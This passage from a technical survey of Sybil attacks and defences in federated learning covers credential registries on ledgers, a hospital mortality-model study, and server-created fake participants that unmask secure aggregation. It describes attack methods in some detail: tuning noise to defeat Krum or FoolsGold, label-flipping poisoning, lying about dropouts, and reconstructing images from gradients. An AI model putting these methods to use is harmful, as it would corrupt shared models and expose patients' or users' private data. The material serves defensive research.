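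Bans can also expire. In WhiteCloak, a ban can end automatically after a fixed time if the participant has committed no further offences. In Friedman and Resnick's model, short punishments can be enough to deter cheats when names are permanent, because a cheat loses more from being cheated for one period than it gains by cheating. This doesn't apply to a saboteur who wants to ruin the trained model whatever the punishment. Suppose such an attacker lasts ten rounds before each ban, and a ban lasts 90 rounds. With one identity, it is present a tenth of the time, but with ten it can use them in turn and always be present. Temporary bans therefore only work if each entity has one identity.

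WhiteCloak lets expelled participants appeal. Each participant has to prove cryptographically that its update stays within fixed limits. A participant that considers its ban a mistake can resubmit the proof, along with a hash it submitted earlier to show that the proof is unchanged. The server checks the proof again and lifts the ban if the proof is valid.

This works because WhiteCloak's rules are precise enough for a computer to check. Krum and similar detectors only show that an update differs from the others, and rerunning them would give the same result. To tell whether a hospital's strange update came from malice or unusual patients, an auditor would need access to the hospital's records to examine them or retrain the model on them. The aggregator would also have to keep the signed update and the model from which it was computed. Under secure aggregation, the aggregator can't keep the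 update because it never sees individual updates.

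## A credential gate tested against Sybil majorities

Registration keeps Sybil updates out of a model only if the training software rejects every participant without a valid credential. Tertulino and colleagues built software that does this for a simulated federation of ten hospitals, then attacked it with up to 15 Sybil identities. They ran the same attacks against the median, Krum, FoolsGold and other defences that rely on the content of updates. They also tested attacks by a hospital with a valid credential.

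### Earlier credential frameworks

Researchers had been proposing credentials for federated learning for several years. Abramson, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Trust Framework for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, built a prototype in which a National Health Service authority issued credentials to three simulated hospitals. It used two web standards. A decentralised identifier, or DID, is a name that its owner creates and can prove control of with a private key. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder of such a name. The recipient of a credential checks five things:

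1. The signature matches the issuer's public key, which the recipient looks up on a public ledger.
2. The holder knows a secret number that the issuer signed without seeing it. Someone who merely copied the credential wouldn't know this number.
3. The issuer had the authority to issue this kind of credential. Otherwise anyone could create a DID and certify themselves as a hospital.
4. The issuer hasn't revoked the credential.
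5. The contents of the credential meet the requirements for joining.

The hospitals also checked the researcher coordinating the training, who needed a credential from a regulator. A malicious researcher could send out a fake model that copies patient data instead of learning from them. *Privacy and Trust Redefined in Federated Machine Learning* (2021) used the same arrangement, and the coordinating researcher tested the model on separate data after each hospital's turn.

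A DID alone doesn't prevent Sybil attacks. Geng and Jaatun (2021) argue in *DID-eFed* that their DIDs do, but their system allows each individual only one DID and may require identifying information for it. Zeydan, Blanco and colleagues (2023) describe the opposite practice in *Blockchain-Based Self-Sovereign Identity for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, where an entity can have many DIDs and use a different one for each service so that nobody can connect its activities. Any protection in DID-eFed therefore comes from the check on applicants. DID-eFed also uses its credentials to decide who can run training jobs on the hospitals' data, rather than which hospitals can contribute to a model.

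This early work mostly measured speed. Zeydan and colleagues tested up to 100,000 requests and found that presenting a credential took 33 to 39 milliseconds on average, while offering a new one took 525 to 603 milliseconds. They assumed that registration would keep out or deter malicious drivers, but acknowledged that a malicious driver who registered could still disrupt training. A later journal article on the same approach, *Blockchain-Based Self-Sovereign Identity* (2024), again aimed mainly to make credential operations faster.

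*SA-FLIDS* (Bensaid, 2024) combined credentials with the trimmed mean to train an intrusion detector for medical devices. A table lists credentials as the countermeasure against Sybil attacks, but the experiments used ten legitimate nodes and no Sybils. Tertulino and colleagues see the same gap in other frameworks, including SSI-FL from 2024, which authenticated participants and measured the overhead but did not show how authentication protects the trained model.

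### From a licence to an accepted update

The registry in the hospital study is a smart contract, a program stored on a ledger that many computers keep copies of. All of these computers run the program on the same inputs, so no single operator can change the result. Each hospital has an address on the ledger, computed from its public key. A hospital joins and contributes as follows:

1. The issuer, for example a ministry of health, checks the hospital's licence.
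2. The issuer signs a credential that contains the hospital's address, the time of issue and an expiry time.
3. The registry receives the credential, verifies the signature and marks the address as authorised.
4. In each round, the hospital trains the shared model on its own records, computes the SHA-256 digest of the result and sends this digest to the registry in a signed transaction.
5. The registry records the digest if the sender's address has a current authorisation. If not, it rejects the transaction.
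6. The hospital sends the full update directly to the aggregator, which computes the digest again and compares it with the recorded one. The aggregator discards any update without a match.

A Sybil could try to get past the gate by authorising itself, but it can't produce the issuer's signature. If it sent a digest without authorisation, the registry would reject the digest. If it bypassed the registry and sent an update straight to the aggregator, the aggregator would find no recorded digest for that update.

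The digest commits the hospital to its update. Once the ledger has recorded the digest, the hospital can't submit a different update for that round, and nobody can replace the update on its way to the aggregator, because a different update would have a different digest. The digest also helps settle disputes. If a hospital denies having sent a harmful update, the matching digest can be found on the ledger in a transaction signed with the hospital's key. NVIDIA FLARE's login tokens don't provide this proof.

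### Expiry and revocation

The registry checks expiry and revocation whenever a digest arrives, so revocation takes effect with the hospital's next digest, without the delay of the sahajBERT passes. Revocation does not undo earlier contributions. If the registry has already recorded the hospital's digest for the current round, the aggregator still uses that update.

Anyone can copy an old credential from a public ledger and submit it again. Suppose the issuer gives a hospital a credential on 1 March that is valid until 31 August, then revokes it on 10 June. If someone resubmits the credential on 11 June, the issuer's signature is still valid and the credential hasn't expired, so a registry that checks only the signature and expiry date would let the hospital back in.

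To prevent this, the registry stores a time $m_a$ for each address $a$. This is the issue time of the last credential it accepted for that address or the time of the last revocation, whichever is later. It accepts a new credential with issue time $t$ only if

$$t>m_a$$

In the example, $m_a$ is 10 June, so the registry rejects the March credential but would accept one issued on 20 June. The rule also prevents an old credential from undoing a renewal. If the hospital had stayed in good standing and received a second credential on 1 August, valid until February, an attacker might resubmit the first one to move the expiry date back to 31 August. The registry would reject it because it had already accepted a newer credential.

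As in FLARE, only the issuer can stop one hospital from holding two places in the federation. For example, a hospital that loses its private key, gets a credential for a new address, and later finds the old key will hold two places unless the issuer has revoked the old address.

### What the proof guarantees

Tertulino and colleagues prove that no update from an identity without a valid credential can influence the model, provided that four assumptions hold:

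- **The issuer** gives credentials only to real, eligible hospitals.
- **The cryptography** works, so nobody can forge a signature or find two updates with the same digest.
- **The ledger** doesn't accept transactions with a forged sender, and any change to its records is detectable.
- **The aggregator** uses only updates that the registry has admitted.

Under these assumptions, all three of the Sybil's attempts described above fail. The proof covers access control but not the quality of the updates that get through.

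The first assumption matters most. To create a Sybil identity, an attacker now has to deceive or bribe the issuer instead of just making a new key pair. How much protection this gives depends on how thorough the issuer is. If it wrongly approved one fake hospital in 50, an attacker who could file 500 applications would get about ten credentials, enough to match ten honest hospitals. The ledger can't prevent such mistakes, but it records every authorisation publicly, so members of the federation can look for hospitals they have never heard of.

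The fourth assumption means that the hospitals still have to trust the aggregator. The ledger shows which updates the registry admitted, but it can't show that the aggregator computed the new model from exactly those updates. Proving that would require additional cryptography or secure hardware, and the design includes neither.

### Ten simulated hospitals

Tertulino and colleagues trained a small neural network with 4,225 parameters to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They used 546,028 admissions of 223,452 adults, and 11,801 of those admissions ended in death. The model's inputs came from seven variables: age, sex, race, insurance, the first hospital unit, and the numbers of diagnosis and procedure codes.

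The admissions were split among ten simulated hospitals of very different sizes. In one random split, the smallest had 8,653 admissions and the largest 105,576, and death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%. Real hospitals would differ in more ways because each has its own coding practices and mix of patients, while these records all came from a single hospital system. The model served as a test case for security and couldn't warn doctors in time, because the counts of diagnosis and procedure codes are complete only when a patient leaves.

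Only 2.16% of admissions ended in death, so a model that always predicted survival would be right almost 98% of the time. The study therefore mainly uses a measure called AUC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $s$ is the risk score that the model assigns, then

$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{\text{died}}>s_{\text{survived}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{died}}=s_{\text{survived}})$$

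for one randomly chosen admission that ended in death and one that didn't. An AUC of 0.87 means that the model gives the higher score to the patient who died in 87% of such pairs. Random scores give 0.5, as does giving everyone the same score. An AUC near zero means that the model ranks patients backwards, with survivors at the top of the risk list.

Without an attack, 100 rounds of federated training gave an AUC of 0.869. Training on all the records pooled together gave 0.876, and hospitals that trained alone averaged 0.852. Federated training helped hospitals with few deaths the most. In one split, three hospitals with death rates below 1% gained between 0.05 and 0.08 in AUC, while two with rates near 10% gained almost nothing.

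The model was much better at ranking patients than at raising alarms. At the standard threshold, one of the trained models identified 1,839 of 2,360 deaths but also raised 17,906 false alarms.

Tertulino and colleagues reported much more favourable figures than these when they first published the study in February 2026, with an AUC of 0.954 and a computing overhead below 0.12%. In the revised study, they put the overhead at about 1%.

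### Identical Sybils

In the attack experiments, training lasted 50 rounds and the Sybils joined in round 10. There were 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils, making up 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of all participants. At first, every Sybil sent the same random vector and declared the average size of an honest hospital. Tertulino and colleagues configured each robust rule for the actual number of Sybils, up to the maximum it could handle, which gave the rules an advantage they wouldn't have in practice.

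Plain averaging's AUC fell to 0.826 with two Sybils and 0.568 with five. The robust rules worked well while the Sybils were a minority. With five Sybils, the median reached an AUC of 0.892. With ten, its model gave every patient the same score, while Krum and the trimmed mean did worse than chance. Whenever a rule returned the Sybils' vector unchanged, the result was a random network, with an average AUC of 0.418.

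Norm clipping, which limited every update to the median length for that round, still kept the AUC at 0.880 with ten Sybils. It failed with 15, when the median length came from a Sybil. FoolsGold kept the AUC at 0.888 throughout. It gave the Sybils no weight because their histories were identical.

### Varied Sybils

FoolsGold relies on Sybils resembling each other, so the next attack made them different. Sybil $s$ sent

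$$v+\sigma\varepsilon_s$$

where $v$ is the shared random vector and $\varepsilon_s$ is a random vector of its own. The number $\sigma$ controls how much they differ. Since all these vectors are random and have many entries, the cosine similarity between two Sybils is about $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. For $\sigma=1$ this is 0.5, and the honest hospitals were more similar to each other than that because they were all learning the same medical patterns. FoolsGold therefore penalised the honest hospitals. With only five Sybils, their share of the total weight rose from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26, and the AUC fell to 0.464.

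The noise had the opposite effect on Krum, which looks for updates that lie close together. These are the results with ten Sybils:

| $\sigma$ | Similarity between Sybils | Median | Krum | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | Below 0.5 | 0.888 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.500 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.792 | 0.897 | Failed |

Even slight noise in the Sybils' updates was enough for Krum to withstand the attack. The expected squared distance between two Sybil updates is $2\sigma^2$ per parameter, or about 85 over 4,225 parameters when $\sigma=0.1$, which was evidently more than the squared distance between honest updates. An attacker therefore does better with identical updates against Krum but with varied ones against FoolsGold. No single value of $\sigma$ defeated all three defences, but an attacker who knows which defence is in use can choose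 $\sigma$ to suit it.

### Label-flipping Sybils

Random vectors are easy to recognise because they are much larger than honest updates. In a subtler attack, each Sybil used the same training procedure as everyone else but trained on 5,000 real records with the outcomes swapped, so that deaths counted as survivals and vice versa. This attack requires real patient data, or at least very similar data.

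| Defence | 5 Sybils | 10 Sybils |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Credential gate with plain averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

With ten Sybils, Krum's model ranked patients mostly backwards, and reversing its scores would have given an AUC of 0.887. A hospital that relied on the model would have tended to give the most attention to the patients who needed it least.

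FoolsGold did best here because all the Sybils had the same goal and so sent similar updates. The study didn't test label-flipping Sybils that also disguise themselves with noise, or attacks designed to defeat a particular rule, so it probably understates how vulnerable these defences are. PoisonedFL, for example, broke the median with far fewer Sybils.

### Why the gate did not fail

With the gate, the AUC was 0.873 with 2, 5, 10 and 15 identical Sybils, compared with 0.874 without an attack. Fifteen varied or label-flipping Sybils made no real difference either. Tertulino and colleagues point out that this result holds by construction. The Sybils had no credentials, so the aggregator rejected their updates without examining them and combined the same ten hospitals' updates as it would have without an attack. A cleverer attack on the model would have had no more effect.

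The experiments therefore test whether the software works as designed. During training, the registry refused all 385 attempts by Sybils to authorise themselves and all 15,785 digests they submitted. In separate tests, it rejected a forged credential, an expired one, one that belonged to someone else, and a revoked one that the attackers resubmitted. The aggregator rejected updates that didn't match their digests. The training runs used a simpler registry in which the issuer enters approved addresses by hand, so only the separate tests covered expiry and revocation.

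This makes the comparison with the other defences less direct than it appears in the table. The median was tested with ten Sybils inside the federation, whereas the gate's issuer never made a mistake, so no Sybils got in. The results show that robust rules need a limit on the number of Sybils and that a working credential check can provide it, but they don't show how often a real issuer would be fooled.

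A gate can also shut out honest participants by accident. Three of the 31,500 digests from authorised hospitals never reached the ledger, so their hospitals missed those rounds. Tertulino and colleagues attribute this to temporary errors when many experiments ran at once. The gate also does not discourage attackers from flooding the ledger's servers with requests, because rejected attempts carry no penalty. The study does not examine such attacks.

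### Hospitals with valid credentials

In the last experiment, Tertulino and colleagues removed the Sybils and had one or two of the largest hospitals attack instead. Starting in round 10, these hospitals trained on their own records with the outcomes swapped. The gate admitted them because their credentials were valid.

| Attackers | Gate with plain averaging | Gate with the median |
|---|---|---|
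| Largest hospital | 0.746 | 0.894 |
| Two largest hospitals | 0.411 | 0.893 |

These are averages of only three runs, and the runs differed widely. With one attacker, plain averaging ended at 0.886, 0.874 and 0.480, so a single dishonest hospital could ruin the model but didn't always. The 0.480 run used a split that had reached only 0.830 without an attack. With two attackers, the results were 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204.

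The largest hospitals were especially dangerous because they had the most weight in the plain average. In the split described above, the largest held 19% of all admissions. The median counts every hospital equally, so two attackers had only two of the ten votes.

The median had also done well without the gate until Sybils made up half of the participants. With the gate, its AUC was 0.893 whether there were 5, 10 or 15 identical Sybils, because the gate admitted none of them. Tertulino and colleagues therefore recommend the gate followed by a robust rule, and would use plain averaging only if every hospital with a credential is trustworthy.

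The median gave better results than plain averaging even when there was no attack, for reasons that had little to do with security. Under plain averaging, the model peaked within the first ten rounds and then slowly got worse, probably because the hospitals overfitted to their own data. Using separate validation data to choose the best early round raised plain averaging's score to 0.889, close to the median's.

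It is uncertain how far the recommendation extends beyond this experiment, which did not include attackers who colluded on a sophisticated attack, targeted particular patients or lied about the size of their data. Five dishonest hospitals out of ten would break the median's guarantee, and PoisonedFL suggests that a well-designed attack might need fewer. Like FoolsGold, the median also rules out secure aggregation, which would hide individual updates that can reveal information about patients.

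### What the gate costs

Recording a digest on a ledger that ran on the same computer as the training took about 50 milliseconds, or 1% of the five seconds each hospital needed to train in a round. Public networks are slower. Tertulino and colleagues measured a typical delay of 1.2 seconds on a test version of Arbitrum, a rollup (a network that processes transactions in batches and anchors them to Ethereum). On a test version of Ethereum itself, the delay was 10.6 seconds, about twice the training time, so hospitals would have to start the next round while they wait for confirmation.

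The delay is the same for larger models, so it would hardly matter for one that takes an hour to train per round.

Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. The price of gas is in gwei, or billionths of an ether, the network's currency. Recording ten hospitals' digests took 468,730 units. At 20 gwei per unit and \$3,000 per ether, a round costs

$$468{,}730\times 20\times 10^{-9}\times \$3{,}000\approx \$28$$

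or about \$2,800 for 100 rounds. On Arbitrum, with an assumed price of 0.1 gwei, a round costs about \$0.14, leaving out a fee for storing data on Ethereum. Both prices fluctuate a lot. At 1 gwei, a round on Ethereum would cost only \$1.41. An upgrade that was already running on Ethereum's test network in October 2026 makes the same operations more expensive, and would raise the \$28 to about \$37.

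The registry that checks signed credentials costs about a dollar more per round on Ethereum. At the same prices, authorising a hospital costs \$4.81 and revoking its authorisation costs \$3.16. These sums are small for a group of hospitals. Checking licences and running an issuer probably cost far more, but the study doesn't estimate those costs.

### A ledger or ordinary certificates

The gate doesn't need a ledger to keep Sybils out. The same issuer could sign ordinary certificates like those that secure websites, and the aggregator could refuse connections from anyone without one. Tertulino and colleagues say that this would exclude Sybils just as well. The two designs differ in who enforces the rule and who can check that it was followed.

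| | Ordinary certificates | Ledger registry |
|---|---|---|
| Who refuses outsiders | The aggregator's operator | A program that every ledger node runs |
| Where the record of admissions is | In the operator's logs | On the ledger, open to all members |
| Using several aggregators | Each keeps its own list of trusted issuers | All read the same registry |
| Proof of who sent which update | Needs a separate signed log | Included |
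| Cost per round with ten hospitals | Negligible | About \$0.14 to \$28, or the cost of running a private ledger |
| Added delay | Milliseconds | About 1 to 11 seconds on public test networks |

The ledger is most useful if the hospitals don't want to rely on one operator. Suppose a university runs the aggregator and quietly admits a partner company that has no credential. With certificates, the evidence would be in the university's own logs, which it could edit, but with the registry, an auditor who obtained the updates behind the model would notice that one had no matching digest in the ledger.

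But the auditor would first need those updates, and nothing in the ledger requires the university to hand them over. Hospitals that don't trust the operator to keep the admission records must still trust it to compute the model correctly. This weakens the case for a ledger unless the federation can also verify the computation.

A ledger also reveals more than a private log. Acheme and Edegbe (2026) criticise earlier trust frameworks for relying on ledgers that add computation and risk leaking metadata. Even if it holds no patient data, a public registry shows which addresses contributed and when. Anyone who learns which hospital owns an address can follow that hospital's participation from round to round. Tertulino and colleagues released code for an anonymous version of their registry but didn't evaluate it.

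Their training runs also used a ledger with only one node, so they tested the admission rules but not the benefit of having many parties enforce them. The registry again rejected every attack on the public test networks, which did have many nodes, but these tests involved five simulated participants and no training. A group of hospitals could avoid the fees and much of the exposure by running a private ledger together, an option Tertulino and colleagues suggest but didn't try. For members willing to trust one operator, the researchers consider ordinary certificates simpler and cheaper.

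## Fake participants created by the server

Whoever runs the aggregator can also create fake participants, usually to read an honest participant's data rather than to spoil the model. In the attacks discussed so far, the attacker has mostly been an outsider, and the aggregator has tried to keep fakes out.

An update can reveal a lot about the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard model that predicts the next word. Such a model usually has some parameters tied to individual words, and a phone's update changes a word's parameters only if the owner has typed that word. Anyone who sees the update can therefore list the words the owner typed. With secure aggregation, the server learns only that somebody in the group typed a word, not who.

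### Masks that cancel out

In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) have every two participants agree on a random number, a mask, for each parameter. One of them adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. Participant $u$, whose value is $x_u$, sends

$$y_u=x_u+\sum_{v>u}s_{u,v}-\sum_{v<u}s_{v,u}\pmod R$$

where $s_{u,v}$ is the mask that $u$ shares with $v$. The "mod $R$" means that totals wrap round at some large number $R$, as hours do on a clock, so each masked value looks random. When the server adds everything up, each $s_{u,v}$ occurs once with a plus sign, in $y_u$, and once with a minus sign, in $y_v$. This leaves

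$$\sum_u y_u=\sum_u x_u\pmod R$$

Here is an example with three participants and $R=100$:

| Participant | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | +70 +45 | 35 |
| 2 | 35 | −70 +80 | 45 |
| 3 | 10 | −45 −80 | 85 |
| Sum | 65 | 0 | 165, which wraps round to 65 |

Each participant publishes a public key. Any two participants can then compute the same secret, each using its own private key and the other's public key, and expand it into a mask. They therefore don't have to send each other whole masks, which would be as large as the model.

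If a participant loses its connection before sending its update, its masks no longer cancel. Each participant therefore splits the key that generates its masks into shares and gives one to each of the others, and any $t$ shares are enough to restore the key. But a server could then claim that a participant had dropped out, collect the shares and unmask an update that it had received. To prevent this, each participant adds a second mask and splits the secret that generates it in the same way. For each participant, the honest others give the server shares of one secret or the other, but never both.

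### Reading the fifth update

Suppose the server created four of the five participants. The fakes submit 35, 10, 5 and 15, and the honest participant submits 20. The masks cancel, and the server gets the sum, 85. It subtracts the 65 it already knows and is left with the honest participant's 20. The server hasn't broken any cryptography, because the protocol is designed to hide everything except the sum. *AnoFel* (Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi, 2023) excludes this case from its security definition by requiring at least two honest participants in every round.

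A server needs fewer fake participants if it lies about who has dropped out, as Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lotto*. Suppose a round has 100 participants, 40 of them fake, and restoring a secret takes 70 shares. The server tells 30 honest participants that Alice has dropped out and tells the other 30, including Alice, that she hasn't. The first group hands over shares of one of her secrets, and the second group hands over shares of the other. The fakes supply 40 shares of each. The server now has 70 shares of each secret and can remove all of Alice's masks, even though 59 other honest participants took part.

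With $s$ participants, this attack requires $2t-s$ fakes. Bonawitz and colleagues set $t$ just above two thirds of the participants, which protects against the attack when less than a third of participants are fake. A higher $t$ would protect against more fakes but allow fewer genuine participants to drop out.

### Diluted privacy noise

Even the sum of participants' updates can reveal something about them, so they may also add random noise to each update. Differential privacy measures how well the noise hides each participant. With a privacy level of $\varepsilon$, one participant's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance for failure.

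Noise makes the model less accurate, so each participant adds only a small share. If $n$ participants each add independent noise with variance $\sigma^2/n$, the sum has the planned variance $\sigma^2$. If $m$ of them are fake and add none, the variance is

$$(n-m)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}=\frac{n-m}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

If 90 of 100 participants are fake, a tenth of the planned noise variance remains, so the typical size of the noise falls to about 32% of what was planned. With 99 fakes, it falls to 10%.

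Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, point out that the server knows what noise its fake participants added and can subtract it. Making the fakes prove that they had added their share of the noise therefore wouldn't help.

Jiang and colleagues calculated the privacy loss for 700 participants who trained a model on FEMNIST, with 70 taking part in each of 50 rounds. When 40% of them added no noise, the privacy loss reached $\varepsilon=11.8$ instead of the planned $\varepsilon=6$, which raised $e^{\varepsilon}$ from about 400 to more than 130,000.

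Some newer methods correlate the noise across rounds, so less is needed overall. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) warn in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* that a server could repeat a round with a different group of fake participants and use the correlations to work out earlier noise. Honest participants wouldn't notice the repetition because the group had changed.

### Who keeps the list of keys

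Phones usually can't contact each other directly, so their messages pass through the server. This allows another attack, in which the server sends Alice public keys that it made itself and claims that they belong to the other participants. Alice then agrees on all her masks with the server and gives it every share of her secrets. Even if the round has many real participants, none of her messages reach them.

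For this reason, Bonawitz and colleagues assume a public key infrastructure when they consider a malicious server. Every participant registers a key on a public list and uses that key to sign the keys for its masks. Nobody can register in another participant's name. Alice can then check that she is agreeing on masks with registered participants. Without the list, she would have to trust the server to pass on everyone's keys honestly at the start.

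In 2016, Bonawitz and colleagues accepted this risk because phones had no way to authenticate each other. They argued that the code for the key exchange was small enough for outsiders to audit, and that someone who broke into the server after the exchange would gain nothing.

The list prevents the server from impersonating real participants, but it stops fake ones only if someone other than the server controls registration. If the server runs the registry, it can register 99 keys of its own before training starts, and Alice will then receive valid signatures from 99 registered participants. Boenisch and colleagues make this objection, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that protocols of this kind rely on an honest server while participants exchange keys.

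*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) concludes that secure aggregation is unnecessary because participants must trust either the server or a third party. This goes too far, since masks still protect participants from a server that follows the protocol but keeps everything it sees. A trusted third party may well exist too, such as a health ministry that already licenses hospitals.

### Recovering pictures and text

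Boenisch and colleagues carried out the whole attack in simulation. Their server behaves normally in most rounds. In a malicious round, it selects one target, fills the other places with fake participants that send zeros, and sends out a manipulated model.

The manipulation makes the target's update easier to read. A neuron in the model's first layer computes $z=w\cdot x+b$ from an input $x$, such as a picture. If $L$ is the model's error, the gradients for this neuron are

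$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

Dividing the first by the second gives $x$, the picture itself. Normally, many pictures activate the same neuron, so the result is a blend of them. The server therefore chooses weights that make many neurons each respond to only one picture in the batch.

The target's own noise still covers the result, but the same picture often appears at several neurons. In one test, it appeared at as many as 70 out of 1,000. The server groups similar results and averages them, which removes much of the noise. Boenisch and colleagues recovered recognisable CIFAR-10 pictures this way. They also often recovered text from film reviews.

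They then replaced some of the fakes with honest participants. Each round had 50 participants with 20 pictures each:

| Honest participants, including the target | Target's pictures that the server could isolate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 40 | 0% |

The isolated pictures were still noisy, and became noisier as more honest participants joined. The recognisable pictures came from tests with light noise, whose planned standard deviation was a tenth of the maximum length of an update, and heavier noise would have hidden more.

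An operator can add its own devices to a real system. Boenisch and colleagues cite a research project in which Google added 189 of its own devices to the training of the Gboard keyboard. They also suggest that a company's management might not know about an attack that uses this method, since two or three employees can often approve a code change.

Nguyen, Thai and colleagues (2022) show in *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* that a server can estimate one participant's contribution even without fakes. The server selects the target, Alice, and five others for one round, then only the five others for the next. If the model has almost stopped changing, the five send nearly the same parameters both times, so the difference between the two sums is roughly Alice's contribution. In a test on CIFAR-10, the server correctly judged 74% of the time whether a given picture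 was in the target's training data, compared with 50% for guessing. A registry that kept out every fake wouldn't prevent this, because the server would still choose who takes part.

### A fixed list and a random draw

Nguyen and colleagues therefore make the server commit to a list of registered keys, then take the choice of participants out of its hands.

The commitment uses a Merkle tree. The server hashes every key, hashes the results in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left, the root. For four keys with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the root is

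$$H\big(H(h_1,h_2),\,H(h_3,h_4)\big)$$

The server proves that the third key is on the list by supplying $h_4$ and $H(h_1,h_2)$. The key's owner uses these to compute the root and compares it with the published one. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of keys the tree can hold, so a proof in a tree of a million keys needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

The protocol works like this:

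1. Participants register their public keys with the server. The server publishes the root on a blockchain and gives each participant a membership proof.
2. At the start of a round, everyone computes the same random value by hashing together data from blocks that joined the chain during the previous round.
3. Each participant feeds this value into a verifiable random function. Only the holder of a private key can compute the function's output for that key, but anyone can check the output against the public key. Participants whose output falls below a threshold are selected. If the round needs $m$ out of $n$ participants, the threshold gives each a chance of $m/n$.
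4. The server publishes a second root, for the list of selected participants, and sends them proofs that they are on it.
5. A selected participant that gets no valid proof can post its winning output on the blockchain, which forces the server to include it.

Suppose that 100,000 participants have registered, 1,000 of them fake, and each round uses 100. If the server could choose freely, it could put Alice in a round with 99 fakes. With the random draw, a round contains one fake on average, and the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million.

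Nguyen and colleagues measured running time and gas use with a million participants, 1% of whom took part in each of 1,000 rounds. The server needed 7.5 seconds to build the first tree and 5.8 seconds per round to check the outputs, while each participant needed 0.03 seconds per round. The blockchain operations used 57 million units of gas in total, or about \$3.40 per round at the Ethereum prices assumed earlier for the hospital registry.

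Disputes are more expensive, since the measurements imply about 2.1 million units for each one, or \$126 at the same prices. Nguyen and colleagues are considering other networks, such as Avalanche or Solana, where the price may be much lower. But if phone owners can't or won't pay, the server can leave honest phones out and raise the share of fakes.

Lotto, by Jiang and colleagues, does not use a blockchain. Its participants also select themselves with a verifiable random function, but they check each other's outputs and sign the list they received, so they notice if the server sent out different lists. The draw produces about 30% more candidates than the round needs, and the server removes the surplus. If it removes only honest candidates, the expected share of fakes rises by a factor of at most about 1.3.

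One calculation assumes 200,000 participants, 1,000 of whom work for the server, and rounds of 200 participants. A server that chooses participants freely can always push the dishonest share of a round above 5%. With Lotto, the chance that the share exceeds 5% is about one in eight million per round. In tests with up to 700 participants, Lotto made rounds at most about 10% longer.

### Why registration has to close first

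Nguyen and colleagues show why the order of the steps matters with a simpler protocol, in which a fixed formula picks the participants for each round from the registered keys and the round number. Everyone can check the result, but the server can wait until all the others have registered and then try out keys for its fakes. If each key has a 1% chance of selection, the server needs about 100 attempts to find one that the formula will pick for round 500 and about 9,900 to find 99, which a computer can do quickly. The server can also keep trying until the formula picks Alice for the same round. Nguyen and colleagues call this a grinding attack.

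In their own protocol, the server has to publish the list before the blocks that determine the draw exist. The server can still make as many keys as it likes, but it can't predict which ones will be drawn. A system that admits newcomers during training would have to publish a new root each time and use only later blocks for the draw.

The server might instead try to influence the blocks by creating some of them itself. The security proof assumes that honest parties control most of the computing power behind the blockchain, and it allows for the server choosing among a limited number of random values. If the server could choose among 100 values, an outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance for each value would have at most a one-in-ten-million chance overall. The server also can't predict which honest participants each value would select, because that depends on their private keys.

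Lotto uses the round number as the input to the random function. Anyone can predict that number, so Lotto has the key infrastructure generate the selection keys. Otherwise the server could search for keys that would be selected and then register them.

### Fakes that register early

*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses Merkle proofs to ensure that all participants in a round see the same keys. Like any registry entry, a membership proof doesn't show who owns the key, so participants would all see the same keys even if most of them belonged to fake participants created by the server.

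Nguyen and colleagues guarantee only that the honest share of each round stays close to the honest share of the list. Suppose 1,000 real participants register, and the server adds 9,000 keys before registration closes. A round of 100 then contains 90 fakes on average. This reduces the variance of the privacy noise to a tenth and gives the server more than enough fakes to unmask Alice by lying about dropouts. Even if only 30% of the list were fake, about 2% of 100-participant rounds would contain 40 or more fakes.

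The random draw forces the server to create far more fakes. Without it, 99 are enough to isolate anyone in a round of 100, however many people take part overall. With it, the server would need about 430,000 fakes to make up 30% of a list that contains a million real phones. Jiang and colleagues think registering that many identities would be too expensive if each needs a unique, verifiable identifier, and they mention Hong Kong Post, which requires a personal ID for its certificates. But this protects participants only if someone independent of the server checks the identifiers, because a company that controls both the server and the registry can add entries at almost no cost.

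A group of ten hospitals is better protected. All ten can take part in every round, so there is no random selection to manipulate, and each hospital can check the participant list by phoning the other nine. If a health ministry issues the credentials and a university runs the aggregator, the university would have to deceive the ministry to add a fake hospital. This safeguard is lost if the ministry also runs the aggregator.

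Participants who can't rely on an independent registry have other options. Takagi and Hasegawa store the selection records, compute the sum and add the noise in a protected area of the server's processor, where participants can verify what code is running. Randomly chosen participants audit each round, so the server can't choose its own fakes as auditors. However, the more fakes there are among the registered participants, the more likely it is that all the auditors are fake.

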